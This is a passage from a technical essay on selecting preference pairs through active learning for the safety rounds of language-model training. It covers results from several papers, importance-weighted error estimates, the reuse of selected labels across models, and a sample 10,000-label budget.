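Only part of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing pairs. In ordinary training, the starting model wrote all the answers, while the new method updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. Updating them this often did much better than ordinary training even when pairs were chosen at random. The projection that a million labels could match a billion extrapolates far beyond the experiment. A reward model simulated the labellers, and the topics the paper lists, such as writing,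 coding and maths, don't include safety.

One example shows why the method should suit late rounds. When the model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative, its answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The selection rule rated this pair the least informative, and it should rate two differently worded refusals in much the same way. But the rule chooses only between answers to a given prompt. If a safe policy gives the same refusal 16 times, none of the 120 possible pairs is useful, so a late safety round has to select prompts as well. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work.

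*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs, using answers from 30 open models and a large language model as the labeller. The best resulting datasets matched or beat standard ones with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The two rules the paper introduced favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. In safety data, such rules would probably select many mixed pairs, which suit DPO. The rules would be less useful for locating a cost model's zero, which depends on answers close to the boundary. Answers from a single safe policy also vary much less than answers from 30 models. Melikidze and colleagues tested their trained policies on maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

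The most direct test on safety data is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with online DPO on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Its active rule selected the prompts with the least predictable answers, then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. The table shows how often two of the paper's judges preferred the trained policy to its starting point.

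| Policy | GPT-5-mini, random | GPT-5-mini, active | Skywork, random | Skywork, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Across four judges and three policies, active selection had a higher average than random selection in six of twelve cases. Some of its wins came where random selection had led to a collapse in the policy's general abilities. On another dataset, active selection caused such a collapse and random selection did not. Win rates can also hide a collapse. One Gemma-2B policy came to give only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%. Its judge was the reward model from Dai and colleagues, which scores helpfulness, although Oh and colleagues treat it as a safety signal.

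Active selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from nine seconds to three minutes. This matters when a model supplies labels almost for free. If people do the labelling, it is a minor drawback, because three minutes of computing probably costs less than a single label. The more important limitation is that the study tested only one selection rule. It didn't test disagreement among reward models, the rule best suited to screening out pairs of equally good refusals.

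Simulated labellers may also make active learning look better than it is. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies control tasks instead of language models, obtained its main results with labels from a fixed scoring rule. With crowdsourced human labels, none of its active methods beat its random counterpart. People disagree with one another, and a reward model can treat that disagreement as learnable. Melo and colleagues did find savings with human labels, so the problem can be avoided, but a team should test a selection rule on its own labellers before relying on it.

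### How selection distorts measurements

By design, active learning produces a sample that doesn't represent ordinary use. For example, a team might label 1,000 pairs from a pool of 100,000, choosing mostly pairs on which its reward models disagree.

| | Pairs in pool | Pairs labelled | Errors found | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10,000 | 900 | 360 | 11.1 |
| Low disagreement | 90,000 | 100 | 5 | 900 |

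The reward model is wrong on 365 of the 1,000 labelled pairs, an error rate of 36.5%. To estimate its error rate on the whole pool, the team weights each label by one divided by the pair's chance of selection:

(360 × 11.1 + 5 × 900) / 100,000 ≈ 8.5%

According to *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022), these weights remove the bias but add variance. In the example, one more error among the low-disagreement pairs would raise the estimate by 0.9 points. The margin of error is about 3.9 points, compared with 1.7 for 1,000 pairs chosen at random. The labels that are best for training can therefore give a less precise estimate than randomly chosen ones.

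Weighting also works only if every pair has some chance of selection. If the team takes the 1,000 pairs with the highest scores, the other 99,000 have no chance, and no weight can make up for their absence. It is better to draw pairs at random, with a higher probability for higher scores, and record each probability.

Selection favours pairs the reward model is likely to get wrong, so a reliability plot of those pairs would make the model look worse calibrated than it is on ordinary pairs. Selection can also make a cost model too strict about ambiguous answers if it raises the share of unsafe answers in the training data. Keeping data from old rounds can have the same effect.

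Whether to apply the weights during training is a separate decision. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) warns that without a correction, some methods may never reach the best predictor, even with unlimited labels. But *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), which derives corrective weights of its own, finds that the bias from selective labelling hurts simple models such as linear regression and can help neural networks generalise. Reward and cost models are neural networks, so a reasonable default is to train them without the weights, use the weights for error estimates, and check the cost model's zero on a random sample. This also avoids a problem that arises when reweighting old rounds, where a few very large weights could dominate training.

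### Labels chosen for a model that the team later replaces

The labels usually outlast the reward model that selected them, so a different model may later be trained on them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) compared the results of training a model on data selected by a different model, on randomly chosen data, and on data the model had selected for itself.

*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that earlier work found it unreliable to train one model on data selected using another on standard language tasks. The paper studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and finds that reusing selected data is generally reasonable but still fails in some cases. At worst, the new model performs worse than it would have with randomly chosen data.

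If a pair is labeled because this year's reward models disagree about it, the label may be of no use in training next year's models, which may not disagree about that pair. Neither paper studied preference data, so the size of this problem for preference data is unknown. It is still a reason to include some randomly chosen pairs in every round, since their selection doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses. The team should also record which models and which rule it used to select each pair, so that it can later test whether the labels still help.

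### A budget for 10,000 labels

The following split illustrates one way to divide the labeling budget in a third or fourth round, when the policy already refuses most harmful requests. No experiment has shown it to be the best. At the price Dai and colleagues paid, about 74 cents a pair, labeling every pair in the budget would cost around $7,400.

| Group | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary prompts | 3,000 | 30% |
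| Borderline prompts | 2,000 | 20% |
| Red-team prompts | 3,000 | 30% |
| Pairs selected by disagreement | 2,000 | 20% |

The random group gives estimates for ordinary use that need no weighting. It has one pair for each of 3,000 prompts, so finding no harmful answers would put the harm rate below about 1 in 1,000. The team keeps 1,600 of these pairs out of training, which is enough for four bands of 400 in a reliability plot if the score gaps are spread evenly. The other 1,400 help keep the training data close to ordinary use and will still be useful when a new reward model replaces the current one.

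Borderline prompts get 2,000 labels because the other groups contain few examples that penalise needless refusals. That is about 140 pairs for each of the 14 categories of harm. Where possible, each pair should contrast a useful answer with a refusal. If the policy never refuses a prompt, an earlier version can supply the refusal.

The red-team group supplies most of the harmful answers. If attacks produce harmful answers 20% of the time, up to 32% of the group's pairs will be mixed, which is 960 pairs, or about 70 per category. Using all 10,000 labels on prompts with a harm rate of 2.45%, the final rate from Dai and colleagues, would give at most about 480 mixed pairs. Most of the red-team group should be new attacks, because the team can rerun old ones and pay for preference labels only if one succeeds again.

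The disagreement group is smaller because the evidence for it on safety data is weak and because selecting by disagreement misses errors that all the models share. The team could sample four answers to each of 20,000 unlabelled prompts, which gives 120,000 candidate pairs, and draw pairs with probabilities that rise with disagreement. Taking at most one pair per prompt limits near-copies. The team should measure disagreement with both reward and cost models, since a pair can be easy to rank for helpfulness but disputed on safety. The 2,000 labels could cover 1,600 pairs, with a second labeller judging 400 of them. If the two labellers often disagree, the rule is selecting pairs that people find ambiguous.

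The team can use the same budget to test whether the selected pairs are worth labeling. It trains one reward model on the borderline and red-team labels plus the 1,400 random pairs, and another on the same labels plus 1,400 of the selected pairs. It then compares the two models on the 1,600 held-out pairs and on the fixed test set. It trains and compares two cost models in the same way. If the selected pairs improve neither result, the team can use the next round's 2,000 labels for new red-team prompts, or for borderline prompts if wrongful refusals are rising.
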